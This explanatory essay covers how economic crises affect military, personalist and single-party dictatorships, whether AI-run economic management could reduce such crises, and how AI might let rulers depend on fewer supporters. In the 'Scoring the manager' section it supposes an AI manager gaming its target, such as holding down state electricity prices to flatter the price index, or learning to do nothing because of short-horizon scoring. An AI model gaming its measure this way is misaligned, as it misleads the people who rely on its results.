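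Plotters seize the palace and the radio station to convince undecided officers that everyone else has already gone along. In Spain in 1981, the plotters occupied parliament, but King Juan Carlos telephoned senior commanders to say he would resist. Many of them concluded that the rest of the army would stay loyal, and one conspirator later advised plotters to "cut the King's phone line" in the next attempt.

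An army leaves government by the same logic. Officers may quarrel over a devaluation or the next president until governing together is worth less than 3 to the minority. Both factions then prefer to return to the barracks, and a military president who announces elections can take most of the army along. Hardliners can also move first, as Galtieri did against Viola, though Geddes thinks they run a greater risk. Most officers lose little by leaving, as Haggard and Kaufman also argue. Geddes adds that prosecutions for human rights abuses have been rare just after military rule, which makes Argentina an exception.

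Party politicians face different payoffs. In a single-party regime, each faction scores 4 when both hold office and 1 when neither does. If only one holds office, it scores 3 and the other scores 2. Each faction therefore does better by staying in office whatever the other does (4 rather than 2, or 3 rather than 1), so even a bitter quarrel gives neither a reason to give up power.

In a personalist regime, the ruler decides how much to share with the inner circle, whose other members decide whether to plot. Suppose a rival faction receives benefits worth 10 if it stays loyal, while a plot would gain it 100 if it succeeded and lose it 20 if it failed. With a 10 per cent chance of success, plotting is worth 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 20 = −8, so the faction stays loyal. If the ruler falls ill and the chance rises to 30 per cent, plotting is worth 30 − 14 = 16, which is more than the faction receives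 by staying loyal.

Geddes's theory fits Argentina in 1980 and 1981 well. Bolivia fits less well because, according to Geddes, it was one of the countries where officers had long used a military career to get rich. She expects officers to care less about the army as an institution when that motive dominates, and García Meza's circle did cling to power while the army was splitting.

### How long each kind of dictatorship lasts

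Geddes tested the theory on nearly all the dictatorships, apart from monarchies, that existed between 1946 and 2000, lasted at least three years and ruled more than a million people. Of those that had ended by 2000, military regimes lasted 8.5 years on average, personalist regimes 15 years and single-party regimes nearly 24. The averages leave out governments that a foreign army kept in place, such as those of eastern Europe.

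These averages could mislead, because military rule was most common in Latin America and personalist rule in Africa, which was much poorer. Geddes therefore estimated how regime type affects the risk of breakdown after controlling for income, growth, region and foreign occupation. She estimated that military regimes had more than three times the risk of personalist regimes (a hazard ratio of 3.62), and single-party regimes about a third of the risk of personalist regimes (0.33).

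Suppose a personalist regime has a 4 per cent chance of falling in any year. A military regime in similar circumstances would have a chance of about 14.5 per cent, and a single-party regime about 1.3 per cent. If those risks stayed the same for ten years, 66 per cent of the personalist regimes would survive, compared with 21 per cent of the military ones and 88 per cent of the single-party ones.

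Part of this gap may come from how Geddes classified regimes. A general who stays in office for years often gathers power into his own hands, and his government may then count as personalist or as a hybrid. That would leave the shorter-lived juntas in the military group. Pinochet's Chile, for example, is hard to classify. But Geddes's three-year minimum excludes many brief periods of military rule, and including them would have widened the gap. A few disputed cases could also hardly account for a difference as large as that between 3.62 and 0.33.

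Another of Geddes's results is a reason for caution in generalising from Latin America. After allowing for regime type and growth, she found that South American dictatorships were about four times as likely to break down as those in southern Europe, her comparison region. No other region stood out in this way. Geddes suspects that democratic values were widespread in South America and that support for the officers faded once the emergency had passed. If so, a slump of the same size might do less damage to a military government elsewhere.

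### How much low growth adds

Across all the dictatorships in Geddes's sample, each extra percentage point of growth in income per person, averaged over two years, lowered the risk of breakdown by about 6 per cent. If an economy goes from growing at 3 per cent to shrinking at 5 per cent, the risk rises by about 64 per cent. This increase is substantial but much smaller than the difference in risk between personalist and military regimes.

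Geddes then let the effect of growth vary by regime type. The last column of the table, calculated from her estimates, shows how the same fall in growth changes the odds of breakdown (the chance that a regime falls divided by the chance that it survives). The personalist figure in that column also covers most hybrid regimes.

| Regime | Average life (years) | Risk relative to personalist regimes | Odds of breakdown after the fall in growth |
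|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 8.5 | 3.62 | × 2.8 |
| Personalist | 15 | 1 | × 1.3 |
| Single-party | nearly 24 | 0.33 | × 2.6 |

Low growth raises the risk of falling by about the same proportion for military and single-party regimes, but by more percentage points for military regimes because their risk is higher to begin with. If a military regime has a 10 per cent chance of falling in a normal year, the slump raises it to about 24 per cent. For a single-party regime that starts at 1 per cent, the same slump raises it to 2.6 per cent. Geddes estimates that military regimes are already fairly unstable when income per person grows by less than about 5 per cent a year, a rate few countries sustain for long. Single-party regimes become noticeably less stable only when income per person shrinks by about 3 per cent a year.

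Neither difference from the personalist group quite reaches statistical significance. If growth mattered equally in every kind of dictatorship, chance would still produce a gap as large as the military one about 11 times in 100, and a gap as large as the single-party one about 13 times, while researchers usually want fewer than 5. The evidence that military regimes are short-lived is therefore much stronger than the evidence that slumps are the reason. Geddes also finds that military regimes have sources of weakness besides the economy.

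The weak effect on personalist regimes is surprising because Geddes had expected economic disaster to be one of the two things that bring them down. She suggests that such a ruler can keep paying a small circle of supporters while everyone else gets poorer, though she could not yet show this.

### Counting crises instead of regimes

Pei and Adesnik listed 93 economic crises in Asia and Latin America between 1945 and 1998 and looked at what followed. According to Brower and Carothers, they defined a crisis as inflation above 15 per cent in a year when output stagnated or fell. The crises contributed to a change of regime in 30 cases, usually after a delay of 18 to 30 months. The government changed in only about 18 of the other 63 cases.

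| Political system | Crises | Changes of regime | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracies | 40 | 10 | 25% |
| Restricted democracies and military regimes | 34 | 17 | 50% |
| One-party regimes | 10 | 0 | 0% |

Half is a high rate, but some of these regimes would have fallen without a crisis. Military regimes in Geddes's sample lasted 8.5 years on average, which implies that about 12 per cent fell each year, or 27 per cent over thirty months. On that rough comparison, a crisis nearly doubled the risk of collapse.

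Pei and Adesnik's count is weak evidence that one-party regimes are immune to economic crisis. These regimes last 24 years on average, so about one in ten would fall in any thirty months anyway. Ten of them would all survive that long about a third of the time by luck alone.

Two of their other findings fit poorly with the simple explanation that the debt crisis ended military rule. In Latin America, severe crises did not always cause more instability than mild ones. Crises were also less likely to change a regime in the 1980s and 1990s than in the two decades before.

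### Why the studies conflict

Krishnarajan reviewed the large statistical studies of economic crisis and political instability and found them almost evenly split. On coups, for example, four studies found a clear effect, five found none, and one found an effect only under certain conditions. Of the four studies on the fall of dictatorships, two found a clear effect, one had mixed results, and one, by Gasiorowski, found no significant effect.

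He gives three reasons for the disagreement. Most researchers looked for one average effect, although a crisis may matter only in some circumstances. Many compared countries as different as Argentina and Sweden and could not measure all the differences between them. Most also measured crises by annual growth, which is a poor guide to how people are living.

Suppose output per person starts at 100 and falls by 10 per cent, then 8 per cent, then 6 per cent. Annual growth has improved each year, but output is now below 78. If output then rises by 4 per cent, the year looks good by annual growth, although people are still 19 per cent poorer than before the slump. Krishnarajan prefers measures that take past income into account. One counts a country as in crisis until output regains its earlier level. Another compares current income per person with its average over the previous five years. If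 output in the example had been steady before the slump, income in the year of recovery would still be 10 per cent below that average.

Krishnarajan repeated an earlier study of coup attempts with several measures of economic crisis to see whether the choice of measure matters. Long slumps had the strongest effect, and bouts of high inflation also mattered. Short shocks, government debt crises, currency crises and banking crises had weaker effects. He thinks this is because discontent takes time to build, and because inflation hurts more people than a bank failure does.

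This could explain why governments survived some of the most dramatic moments of the Latin American crisis. Argentina's largest private bank failed in 1980 and the peso crashed in 1981, but the military stayed in power. Mexico's ruling party survived the announcement of August 1982. Krishnarajan's evidence suggests that years of lost income and rising prices were more dangerous to governments than such moments. But a slump that lowers resistance to a coup may not persuade a general to give up power and hold elections.

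The timing of a crisis also matters. Krishnarajan studied 128 countries that held contested elections between 1952 and 2013 and found that an election held during a crisis raised the risk of a coup for two or three years. He argues that dictators who fear losing votes respond with more repression, which makes them depend more on the army. Bolivia's coups of 1978 to 1980 fit this pattern, but Uruguay and Brazil do not. Both voted in November 1982, during a slump, and their armies let the transition continue.

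### Whether the slump comes first

Political instability can cause a slump, in which case a simple correlation between slumps and regime breakdowns would exaggerate the economy's effect. The correlation could also understate that effect if rulers who fear losing power spend heavily to keep growth up when they are most likely to fall.

Researchers deal with this by looking for changes in growth that a country's own politics could not have caused. In *A Two-Step Theory and Test of Democratic Waves*, Houle, Kayser and Xiang (2014) used growth in the rest of the world, which affects a country through trade and lending, and rainfall, because droughts shrink farm economies and governments cannot control the weather. They studied 125 dictatorships from 1875 to 2004, with rainfall data for 113 of them from 1960 onwards.

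In Houle and colleagues' main analysis, regimes broke down more often when growth was low. The link held when they used rainfall to estimate the effect of growth, but the estimated coefficient was then more than ten times as large, which is hard to believe. They think rain is unlikely to affect regimes except through growth. But they also cite research finding that rising food prices destabilize dictatorships, and drought can raise food prices, so rain could affect regimes that way too. They acknowledge that rainfall explains changes in farming better than changes in industry, so it is of little use for studying the factories of São Paulo.

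The two checks for reverse causation also gave different results. The one based on world growth showed no sign that politics was distorting the result, but the one based on rainfall did. The debt crisis may be better evidence about the direction of causation than most slumps, because the rise in interest rates came from the United States. But each government's policies affected how badly its country was hit, and weak governments may have chosen worse policies.

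The effect in their main results is modest. A dictatorship had a 7.8 per cent chance of breaking down in an average year and about a 10 per cent chance after a severe contraction. Houle and colleagues cite Ulfelder's finding that an economic crisis was the main immediate cause of breakdown in 33 of 43 recent episodes of liberalisation. Both results can be right, because crises are common in dictatorships and many of those that open up will be in one at the time. A study of openings alone leaves out the many dictatorships that had a crisis and stayed closed.

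### What counts as a fall

Researchers can reach different answers partly because they count different events. Houle and colleagues record a breakdown when a leader is removed irregularly, such as by a coup, or when the country becomes democratic. Krishnarajan's study of dictatorships counts only irregular removals, which don't always end a regime. He gives the example of South Korea in 1979, where an assassin killed President Park Chung-hee but the rest of the regime survived. A measure based on irregular removals would also miss the transitions in Uruguay and Brazil, where the officers left on the day their own timetable required.

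Such rules greatly affect how Bolivia is counted. Geddes notes that Przeworski and colleagues treat one dictatorship followed by another as a single dictatorship, which hides most of the upheavals of 1978 to 1982. By Houle and colleagues' rule, García Meza's fall in August 1981 would presumably count as a breakdown, although the army kept power for another 14 months. Under Geddes's definition, the military government of July 1980 to October 1982 would probably not count at all, because it lasted only 27 months.

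Dates can differ even for the same transition. Houle and colleagues count twelve transitions to democracy in Latin America between 1979 and 1986 and attribute the cluster to the debt crisis. But the dataset they use dates Brazil's transition to 1979, six years before a civilian became president and two years before the recession began. It also dates Bolivia's and Ecuador's transitions to 1979, and Peru's to 1980. By these dates, a third of the transitions attributed to the debt crisis came before the recession.

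All these studies also rest on fewer events than their sample sizes suggest. Geddes's main analysis covers 2,118 yearly observations, and her model classifies 94.8 per cent of them correctly. Since roughly one dictatorship in seventeen fell in a given year, simply predicting survival every time would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. (That rate is an estimate from her count of more than 125 regimes that ended after the Second World War.)

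The events are also not independent of one another. Houle and colleagues found that 8 per cent of dictatorships were in a growth crisis when none of their neighbours were, compared with 68 per cent when all of them were. When one rise in US interest rates hits a whole continent, the governments that fall afterwards are not separate pieces of evidence. Anything else that South American countries shared in those years, including the fading of the guerrilla threat, could also have contributed to the transitions.

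### Whether democracy follows

The end of a dictatorship often brings another dictatorship. In Houle and colleagues' sample, only about a quarter of the regimes that broke down gave way to democracy, so they analysed breakdown separately from what followed it. Low growth made a breakdown more likely but had no clear effect on what came next. Democratic neighbours did not make a dictatorship more likely to fall, but they made democracy much more likely once it had. If half of a country's neighbours had become democratic in the past year, a dictatorship that fell had about an even chance of being replaced by a democracy.

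They explain this by what each side can learn from abroad. Protesters study successful uprisings in other countries, but rulers also study them and prepare. Once the old rulers have lost control of the police and the army, only their opponents can act on these lessons. This would help explain why hard times ended democracy in parts of South America in the 1930s but coincided with its return in the 1980s.

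Gasiorowski's results for 97 developing countries also vary by period. High inflation may have helped transitions to democracy in the late 1980s, but it made them less likely from the 1950s to the early 1970s. Recessions helped to bring down democracies.

*Regime Transitions Revisited* (Djuve 2021) extends the record back to the French Revolution, with data on more than 2,000 regimes in almost 200 countries. In these data, growth protected regimes only in two long, turbulent periods, from the 1790s to 1881 and from 1913 to 1995, the second of which includes the Latin American transitions. Krishnarajan, however, found that the link between crises and the irregular removal of dictators was much weaker after the 1960s, so it is unclear whether slumps were especially dangerous to regimes in the 1980s.

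*Economic crisis and regime transitions from within* (Djuve and Knutsen, 2024) examines regime changes that members of the sitting government at least partly bring about. It finds that crises made such changes more likely, but the link was consistent only for changes other than moves towards democracy, including rulers shutting out the opposition and taking more power for themselves. Of the cross-country findings, this one fits least well with the usual account of the debt crisis. A well-known theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson holds, by contrast, that rulers under pressure in a crisis will concede democracy to avoid a worse fate.

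Individual cases still fit Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, such as Zambia, where President Kenneth Kaunda allowed multiparty elections in 1991 after years of economic decline. Djuve considers Peru more typical. Its elected president, Alberto Fujimori, closed Congress in 1992 during a long crisis. The openings in Uruguay and Brazil are consistent with her result, since both began before the slump. In Argentina, the slump first helped a hardliner replace a president who had been talking to the political parties.

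## Would AI-run economic management make such crises rarer?

Slumps make dictatorships somewhat more likely to fall, so a ruler who avoided them could expect to last longer. AI-run economic management, in which AI systems set or largely determine budgets, interest rates, exchange rates and regulation, might make slumps rarer. How much it could have helped in the early 1980s depends on what caused the crises, and there were several causes. The table gives examples from the two policies that caused most of the damage.

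| Cause | Exchange-rate policy | Borrowing boom |
|---|---|---|
| Outside shock | Argentina's devaluations took away Uruguay's customers | US interest rates nearly doubled |
| Technical error | Chile's economists expected wages to fall, though the law tied them to past inflation | Mexico's government overestimated how long oil would stay expensive |
| Missing or false information | Chile's failed banks had reported bad debts of 1 to 12 per cent of loans and lost 30 to 120 per cent | Brazil's statistics probably understated short-term debt |
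| Refusal to act | Argentina's junta let spending outgrow the dollar's planned rise | Bolivia's state bank never tried to collect from Banzer's cotton growers |

### Shocks from abroad

Software in Buenos Aires or Brasília could have advised borrowing less, though it could not have stopped the Federal Reserve from raising interest rates. Suppose a country exports $8 billion a year and wants to keep its interest bill below 40 per cent of that, or $3.2 billion. It can owe $40 billion at an interest rate of 8 per cent, but only $20 billion at 16 per cent. Preparing for the rise in rates that actually happened would have meant borrowing half as much, in years when the real interest rate was close to zero and borrowing less looked expensive.

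Checks of this kind are called stress tests, and AI makes them easier to run. A stress test estimates what would happen if interest rates doubled, without requiring anyone to predict that they will. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, reviewed such uses of AI for the G20 governments in *The use of artificial intelligence for policy purposes* (2025). The report describes systems that draw up crisis scenarios and rerun them with different assumptions.

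Predicting the shock itself is much harder. Financial crises are rare and each one is different, so models that need a lot of data can't do much with them on their own, as the BIS warns. In a slide from *AI and Financial Stability* (2025), the economist Jon Danielsson writes, "When AI is needed the most, it knows the least," a problem he calls wrong-way risk.

In a recent experiment, an economic model was much better at working out the consequences of a shock than at predicting one. *Economic World Model* (Mi, Ming and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated US economy in which a program learned how households behave from survey data. Its one-year forecasts of output, consumption and productive capital for 2024 were all within 0.8 per cent of the actual figures, but it did not predict the fall in output in 2020. When the researchers entered an 8 per cent drop in hours worked for that year,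 simulated output fell by 3.3 per cent and then rebounded by 5.2 per cent in 2021, not far from the actual 6.1 per cent.

Danielsson's point applies less to an AI system that can reason from economic theory than to one that extrapolates from past data. Armando Ribas foresaw the end of Argentina's tablita without needing a large sample of failed ones. A system that reasons as well as a good economist could do the same, though Ribas could not work out from his argument which month the banks would fail.

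Economic shocks also continue to occur. BIS's *Progress and peril* (2026) describes sharp tariff rises, followed by an energy supply crisis after conflict broke out in the Middle East in late February 2026. AI may even contribute to the next shock. According to BIS's *AI and the global economy* (2026), the AI boom is driving an investment surge that relies increasingly on debt, while the eventual productivity gain remains uncertain. The boom also makes the economy harder to assess, because AI raises both demand and supply. Lenders to Latin America in the 1970s had a similar problem, since they could not easily tell whether they were financing new industries or a spending spree.

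### Technical errors in setting policy

People could see without AI that the Argentine peso was becoming overvalued and that Chile's wage law conflicted with its exchange-rate policy. A competent AI manager would very probably have noticed both problems. Deciding when to abandon the exchange-rate policy would have been harder, because devaluing ruins firms that owe dollars, while waiting lets them take on more dollar debt.

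Researchers have begun to test AI systems on decisions about interest rates. Kazinnik and Sinclair (2026), in *FOMC In Silico*, simulated the committee that sets US interest rates. Twelve copies of a language model each played a real member, based on that member's biography and speeches. They received the economic data available before each meeting, discussed it and voted. Over 218 meetings between 2000 and June 2026, the simulated rate missed the actual one by an average of 8.3 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). The simulation matched the committee's decision to raise, cut or hold rates in 198 of those meetings.

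The simulated committee made its largest error in the emergency of March 2020, when the Federal Reserve cut its rate by a full percentage point and the simulation ended up about two thirds of a point higher. It also underestimated the big increases of 2022. Kazinnik and Sinclair used GPT-4o, an old model by now, and a newer one might do better. But the test measures how well AI imitates the Federal Reserve, so a perfect score would require repeating any mistakes the Federal Reserve made.

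Other experiments let AI systems set taxes. *TaxAgent* (2025) and similar projects usually compare the AI planner with a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which sets tax rates based on how much less people earn when taxes rise. *TaxAgent* reports that its planner produced the best social outcome of the four tax systems tested, with more equality and little loss of output.

Mi and colleagues asked a language model to raise output through tax policy, and let it test each proposal in their simulated economy before choosing. By 2025 simulated output was 8.9 per cent higher than when the same model chose without testing, and 10.3 per cent higher in a version with an epidemic. These gains are large, but the simulator that helped to choose the policies also measured their effects. The results show that the language model could use the simulator, but they are little evidence of whether real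 Americans would be richer.

A finance minister deciding whether to borrow could reach opposite conclusions depending on the simulator used. Mi and colleagues ran the same path of heavy early government borrowing through their own model and an established one by the economist Mark Gertler. Consumption initially increased in both models, but output rose by 0.1 per cent in the new one and fell by 0.5 per cent in Gertler's, where the borrowing reduced the stock of productive capital. Mi and colleagues say the comparison cannot establish which model is right.

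Giving an AI system Argentina's figures for 1979 and asking what to do would not be a reliable test of its economic management, because a language model has read what happened next. *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) checked whether language models' forecasts of past economic data showed signs of such hindsight, or of being swayed by the context in the question. None of the modern models tested passed. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025) found that forecasts of share returns and company investment were more accurate where the model was likely to remember the outcome. That advantage disappeared for events after the model's training data ended.

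A model's knowledge of past events doesn't invalidate every test of its forecasting. Kazinnik and Sinclair's model could recall the actual decision for 97 per cent of meetings, yet the simulated committee's average error was 8.2 basis points for meetings before the model's training data ended and 9.1 for later ones, a difference that chance could easily produce. So AI can forecast some routine decisions without remembering them. Replaying the debt crisis would be a much less convincing test, because the crisis is among the best-documented episodes in economic history.

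### Missing and falsified figures

AI could probably have helped most by giving supervisors better information. Chile's banks, which had lent heavily to their owners' companies, looked sound on paper until they failed. Brazil's central bank now uses a system called ADAM to find borrowers whose banks have understated the likely losses on their loans, so that supervisors can make the banks set more money aside. If Chile's supervisors had been able to do this in 1980, they could have acted before the losses grew so large.

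BIS describes other tools that could reveal hidden debts. Project Aurora, which tested ways to detect money laundering, pooled payment data from many banks. When money moves through several banks, no single bank can follow the whole chain, but a program with all the records can trace it. The same approach might show that a bank's loan reached the bank's owner through several companies. Satellite images of lights at night and records of electricity use can show economic activity before official statistics do, and they are harder for a frightened provincial official to fake.

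Central banks also use AI to analyse text. BIS retrained language models on thousands of central bankers' speeches and papers, which raised their accuracy with monetary terms from 50–60 per cent to about 90 per cent. In *Generative artificial intelligence in central banking*, Sirello and Tissot list uses from economic analysis to the oversight of payments. BIS describes a much more limited role for AI than running the economy. It says most central banks will probably use AI as an assistant at first, while people make the decisions, and later hand over narrowly defined tasks.

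A dictatorship would get less from these tools because fear affects what people report. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, reject the common view that AI mainly strengthens dictators. AI systems are biased in democracies too, but there the people it harms can complain publicly, and someone may correct the bias. Where complaining is dangerous, the error goes back into the data. MediaPost's *The Decline of Western Civilization Optimized* quotes their warning that AI can harm autocracies by "reinforcing their own ideologies and fantasies".

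One method in the BIS report shows how this could happen. Researchers filter social media posts about prices and count how many suggest that inflation will rise or fall. In a country that jails people for spreading alarm, people would stop posting their worries first. The measure would then show the most calm while people were quietly buying dollars. A careful manager might trust the data on night lights over the posts, but someone would have to be willing to tell the ruler that the two disagreed.

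*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* offers a theory of why this is so difficult. In its model, repression removes immediate threats but gives the dictator more to lose later. The dictator therefore picks loyal subordinates over competent ones, which makes bad decisions more likely. AI could weaken this link between repression and bad decisions, since a ruler may fear a brilliant finance minister as a rival but need not fear a program in the same way. But loyal officials would still supply the program's figures, so the ruler would get better analysis of the same bad reports.

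### Knowing and refusing to act

Governments ignored many of the warnings in the early 1980s. In 1981, García Meza's government avoided devaluing the currency because it feared unrest, with good reason. An AI manager might have found a less painful adjustment, for instance by keeping bus fares subsidized while ending other subsidies. But it could not have made the adjustment painless, and officers who expected to lose power by acting would still have had a motive to wait.

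Warnings are also often wrong. Suppose crises begin in 10 years out of 100, and a good alarm goes off before 8 of those 10 but also in 18 of the 90 calm years. Only 8 of its 26 alarms, or 31 per cent, are right. A minister who bankrupts every firm with dollar debts in response to such an alarm will usually have done so when no crisis was coming. If the designers make the alarm less sensitive, it will miss more crises. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* describes the same dilemma in surveillance, where a sensitive system leads the police to punish harmless people and a less sensitive one misses real threats.

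The system could be allowed to act without asking permission, and Kazinnik and Sinclair's simulated committee gives some idea of how that might fare under political pressure. In the simulation, the US president demanded an interest rate cut of 100 basis points. When only the chair knew of the demand and proposed the cut, the other members voted it down and the final rate hardly changed. When the president made the demand publicly, the members' own views shifted and the rate fell by about 10 basis points. A public demand for an increase raised the rate by about as much.

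But the choice of members mattered far more. In a scenario with rising unemployment and stubborn inflation, Kazinnik and Sinclair replaced four of the twelve members, either with policymakers known for fighting inflation or with ones known for protecting jobs. By the end of the year, the two committees' rates were 168 basis points apart. A military ruler would choose all twelve members, whether they were people or programs, and could replace any that became inconvenient. The voting rules that stopped the captured chair protect a policy only if the ruler can't change them.

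The tablita, a preannounced schedule of devaluations, was itself an attempt to commit the government to a policy, and it failed once savers suspected that the government would abandon it. Savers would also wonder whether the generals would obey an AI manager when its decisions were painful.

### How people would respond

An AI manager learns from how people behaved under earlier policies, but people change their behaviour when policy changes. The economist Robert Lucas made this objection to economic forecasting in 1976, and it is known as the Lucas critique. For example, data from before Argentina's 1977 bank reform would not have shown how eagerly savers would seek high interest rates afterwards.

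The critique applies with special force to exchange rates, because savers try to guess what the government will do next. Suppose pesos earn 5 per cent a month in the bank and the timetable raises the dollar by 2 per cent. Pesos look better. Now suppose savers think there is some chance of an extra 30 per cent devaluation that month. Dollars become the better choice, on average, once that chance exceeds 10 per cent:

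2 + 0.10 × 30 = 5

If everyone knew that the AI manager would devalue once the peso was 15 per cent overvalued, savers would start buying dollars before then, causing the run the rule was meant to prevent. The manager could keep its rule secret or vary it, but then people would have less reason to trust the timetable and moderate their prices.

*LLM Economist* (2025) finds a similar difficulty in taxation. People's sensitivity to taxes changes with the tax rates, so the best rate changes too, and the planner has to keep recalculating it. That may be manageable for income tax, where people adjust over months or years. Savers fleeing a currency move much faster, as Argentine savers did in early 1981.

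One way around the problem is to test a policy on simulated people first. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, put 100 AI agents in a model of a lakeside town in Nepal, where they worked, shopped and ran businesses. Twenty of them received 5,000 rupees each and spent only 3 or 4 per cent of it over the next two weeks or so, whereas real households typically spend 20 to 50 per cent of a windfall. When tourism boomed, business revenue more than quadrupled, but wages barely moved and the agents changed only 0.3 per cent of the prices on menus. An anti-inflation policy tested in that town would look very successful because the agents rarely change prices.

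Those agents ran on fairly small models, and stronger ones might be more lifelike. But Regmi and colleagues found that switching models changed every outcome they measured, so someone would have to know which model behaved like Argentines. Learning from survey data, as Mi and colleagues did, seems more promising. Their simulated households matched the overall spread of consumption closely, with an overlap of 95 per cent. They were much worse at predicting changes in a particular household's spending, which matter when judging a new policy. The typical error was 88 per cent as large as the normal variation in those changes.

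### When the lenders use AI too

Banks and investors would have AI systems of their own. Suppose ten banks have each lent a country $2 billion, all due this month, and its central bank has reserves of $10 billion. If five banks ask for repayment and the others renew their loans, the central bank can pay. If all ten ask, it can repay only half of what it owes. Each bank therefore does best to renew if the others will, and to get its money out first if they won't. Banks with different opinions might take weeks to panic, but if they all use similar models and the same data, they may all decide to ask for repayment on the same morning.

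In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) use a game-theoretic model and conclude that AI makes crises faster and more severe by amplifying existing weaknesses, such as heavy borrowing and a shortage of ready money. In a later policy brief, Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) stress that AI does not appear to pose a fundamentally new threat. The events of 1982 support this view, since many banks stopped lending at about the same time without computers coordinating them.

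Similar models could also calm a panic if they all predicted that the country would repay its debts, which is most likely when its finances are sound. If the currency is overvalued and the central bank is short of dollars, shared and accurate analysis would probably just make the crisis come sooner. An earlier crisis might be smaller, because firms would have had less time to build up dollar debts. On balance, AI seems likely to reduce slow, avoidable crises more than sudden ones.

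### Scoring the manager

A bad target could cancel much of the benefit of an AI manager's skill. O'Donnell accused the technocrats of the 1970s of pursuing a biased set of indicators, and an AI given the same indicators would pursue them more efficiently. A manager judged on Argentina's inflation would have scored best in 1980, the year the banks failed.

The tax experiments show that a planner may pursue the target it is given even when output falls as a result. When Mi and colleagues told theirs to build up the pension fund, it raised contributions from 9.4 to 17.5 per cent. The fund ended up 87 per cent larger, and output was 2.5 per cent lower. When they told it to maximise a measure of social welfare instead, welfare rose by 34 per cent and output fell by 11 per cent. In a dictatorship the ruler would set the target, and might well choose one that favoured the army or the capital city.

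Scoring a manager too soon creates another problem. In *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting*, Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal (2026) fed hand-picked policies into standard economic simulators and scored the results over a short period, with lower scores being better. In a recession, doing nothing scored 216, a small interest-rate cut, the usual remedy, scored 219, and a larger cut scored 248. A system trained on such scores could learn to do nothing, because the harm from acting comes at once and the benefit several quarters later. Leaving the tablita in 1979 would similarly have meant higher prices straight away and fewer bankruptcies in 1981.

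An AI manager might also improve its score without improving the economy, which AI researchers call gaming the measure. If its target were the consumer price index, it could order state companies to hold down electricity prices, and the index would not count their growing losses. Human governments have done this many times. Supervisors could widen the target to include bank losses and foreign debt, but a badly informed ruler would then have more numbers to check.

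### What fewer crises would mean for a ruler

A simple formula shows how much longer a dictatorship might last if crises became rarer:

yearly chance of exit = chance of crisis × chance of exit in a crisis + chance of no crisis × chance of exit without one

Suppose, with invented values, that there is a 15 per cent chance of a crisis in any year. The ruler has a 30 per cent chance of losing power in a crisis year and a 5 per cent chance in a normal one. The yearly chance of exit is then:

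0.15 × 0.30 + 0.85 × 0.05 = 0.0875

At a constant 8.75 per cent yearly chance of losing power, a dictator's expected length of rule is 1 ÷ 0.0875, or about 11 years. If AI halves the number of crises, the yearly chance falls to 6.9 per cent and expected rule rises to about 15 years. Ending crises altogether would extend it only to 20 years, because dictators also lose power in good times, as Pinochet did.

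The result depends heavily on how dangerous crises are. The table shows the calculation with the invented values and with figures based on two of the cross-country studies. Every version uses the invented 15 per cent chance of a crisis.

| Source of exit chances | Exit in a crisis year (%) | Exit in a normal year (%) | Expected rule (years) | With half as many crises (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
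| Invented | 30 | 5 | 11.4 | 14.5 |
| Geddes, military regimes | 24 | 10 | 8.3 | 9.0 |
| Houle and colleagues, all dictatorships | 10 | 7.8 | 12.3 | 12.6 |

Halving the number of crises would give a military government about nine more months in power by Geddes's estimates, and the average dictatorship about three more months by those of Houle and colleagues. The invented values therefore probably exaggerate the benefit to the ruler, unless crises as deep as those of the 1980s are much more dangerous to rulers than the average crisis.

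The gain would shrink further if Danielsson and Uthemann are right that AI makes the remaining crises worse. With the invented values, halving the number of crises would leave the ruler no safer if the chance of exit in each one rose from 30 to 55 per cent. That is a big increase, so the ruler would probably still be somewhat safer with fewer but harsher crises.

People living under a dictatorship with an AI-managed economy might wait months or years longer for an election, but fewer of them would lose their jobs and savings in the meantime. The slump put more than a fifth of Chile's workforce out of work, and Pinochet still stayed in power. Most dictatorships that fall give way to another dictatorship, so a crash is a harmful and unreliable way to get democracy.

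## Would a ruler who does not need the people react to economic failure?

Economic hardship endangered Latin America's military governments in the 1980s when it led people they relied on, such as business owners, workers, foreign bankers and fellow officers, to stop cooperating. The officers who gave up power did not do so out of sympathy for the unemployed.

AI could make many of these people unnecessary. In the extreme case, AI systems produce most of a country's output, the companies that own them pay most of the taxes, and AI systems do most of the fighting, guarding and logistics in the ruler's forces. No government is in that position today. The closest evidence comes from rulers who needed their people less than most rulers do, because they had oil or foreign aid, or had only a few supporters to satisfy.

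### Paying a small support group

In *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith use selectorate theory to explain how leaders stay in power. The theory describes a political system by the size of two groups. The selectorate is the pool from which a leader can draw supporters, and the winning coalition is the part of that pool whose support the leader needs. In a directly elected presidency, the selectorate is nearly all adults and the winning coalition is half of them. In a junta, both groups are small.

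Leaders can reward supporters with private goods, such as contracts and luxuries, or with public goods, such as national defence, which benefit everyone. With $100 million to spend, a leader can give 1,000 officers $100,000 each, but 5 million voters only $20 each, and the voters would probably benefit more from a new hospital. A leader with a small winning coalition, the group whose support keeps the leader in power, therefore has little reason to spend much on public goods.

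The size of the selectorate matters because supporters have trouble trusting a rival's promises. Once in power, a new leader can drop the people who helped and bring in personal favourites. Take a supporter who expects $10,000 a year for ten years, or $100,000 in all. A rival offers $50,000 for the first year, then $10,000 for each of the next nine to anyone who keeps a place. If the rival will need 100 supporters and can pick them from 125 senior officers, each has about an 80 per cent chance of keeping a place:

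50,000 + 0.8 × 90,000 = 122,000

The officer gains by defecting. If the rival were choosing from 100,000 party members, a supporter's chance of being picked would be 0.1 per cent and the offer would be worth only about $50,090, so the supporter would stay loyal. The officer's incentive to defect may be another reason juntas are short-lived, besides Geddes's point that officers can go back to the barracks.

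AI-operated forces would shrink the group whose support the ruler needs, since the ruler would no longer need thousands of officers. But the people who remained might not be more loyal. If only 25 people in the country could run the systems and the ruler needed 20 of them, each could expect to have a position under a rival too. The ruler would be safer if the systems were so easy to supervise that almost anyone could replace a disloyal commander.

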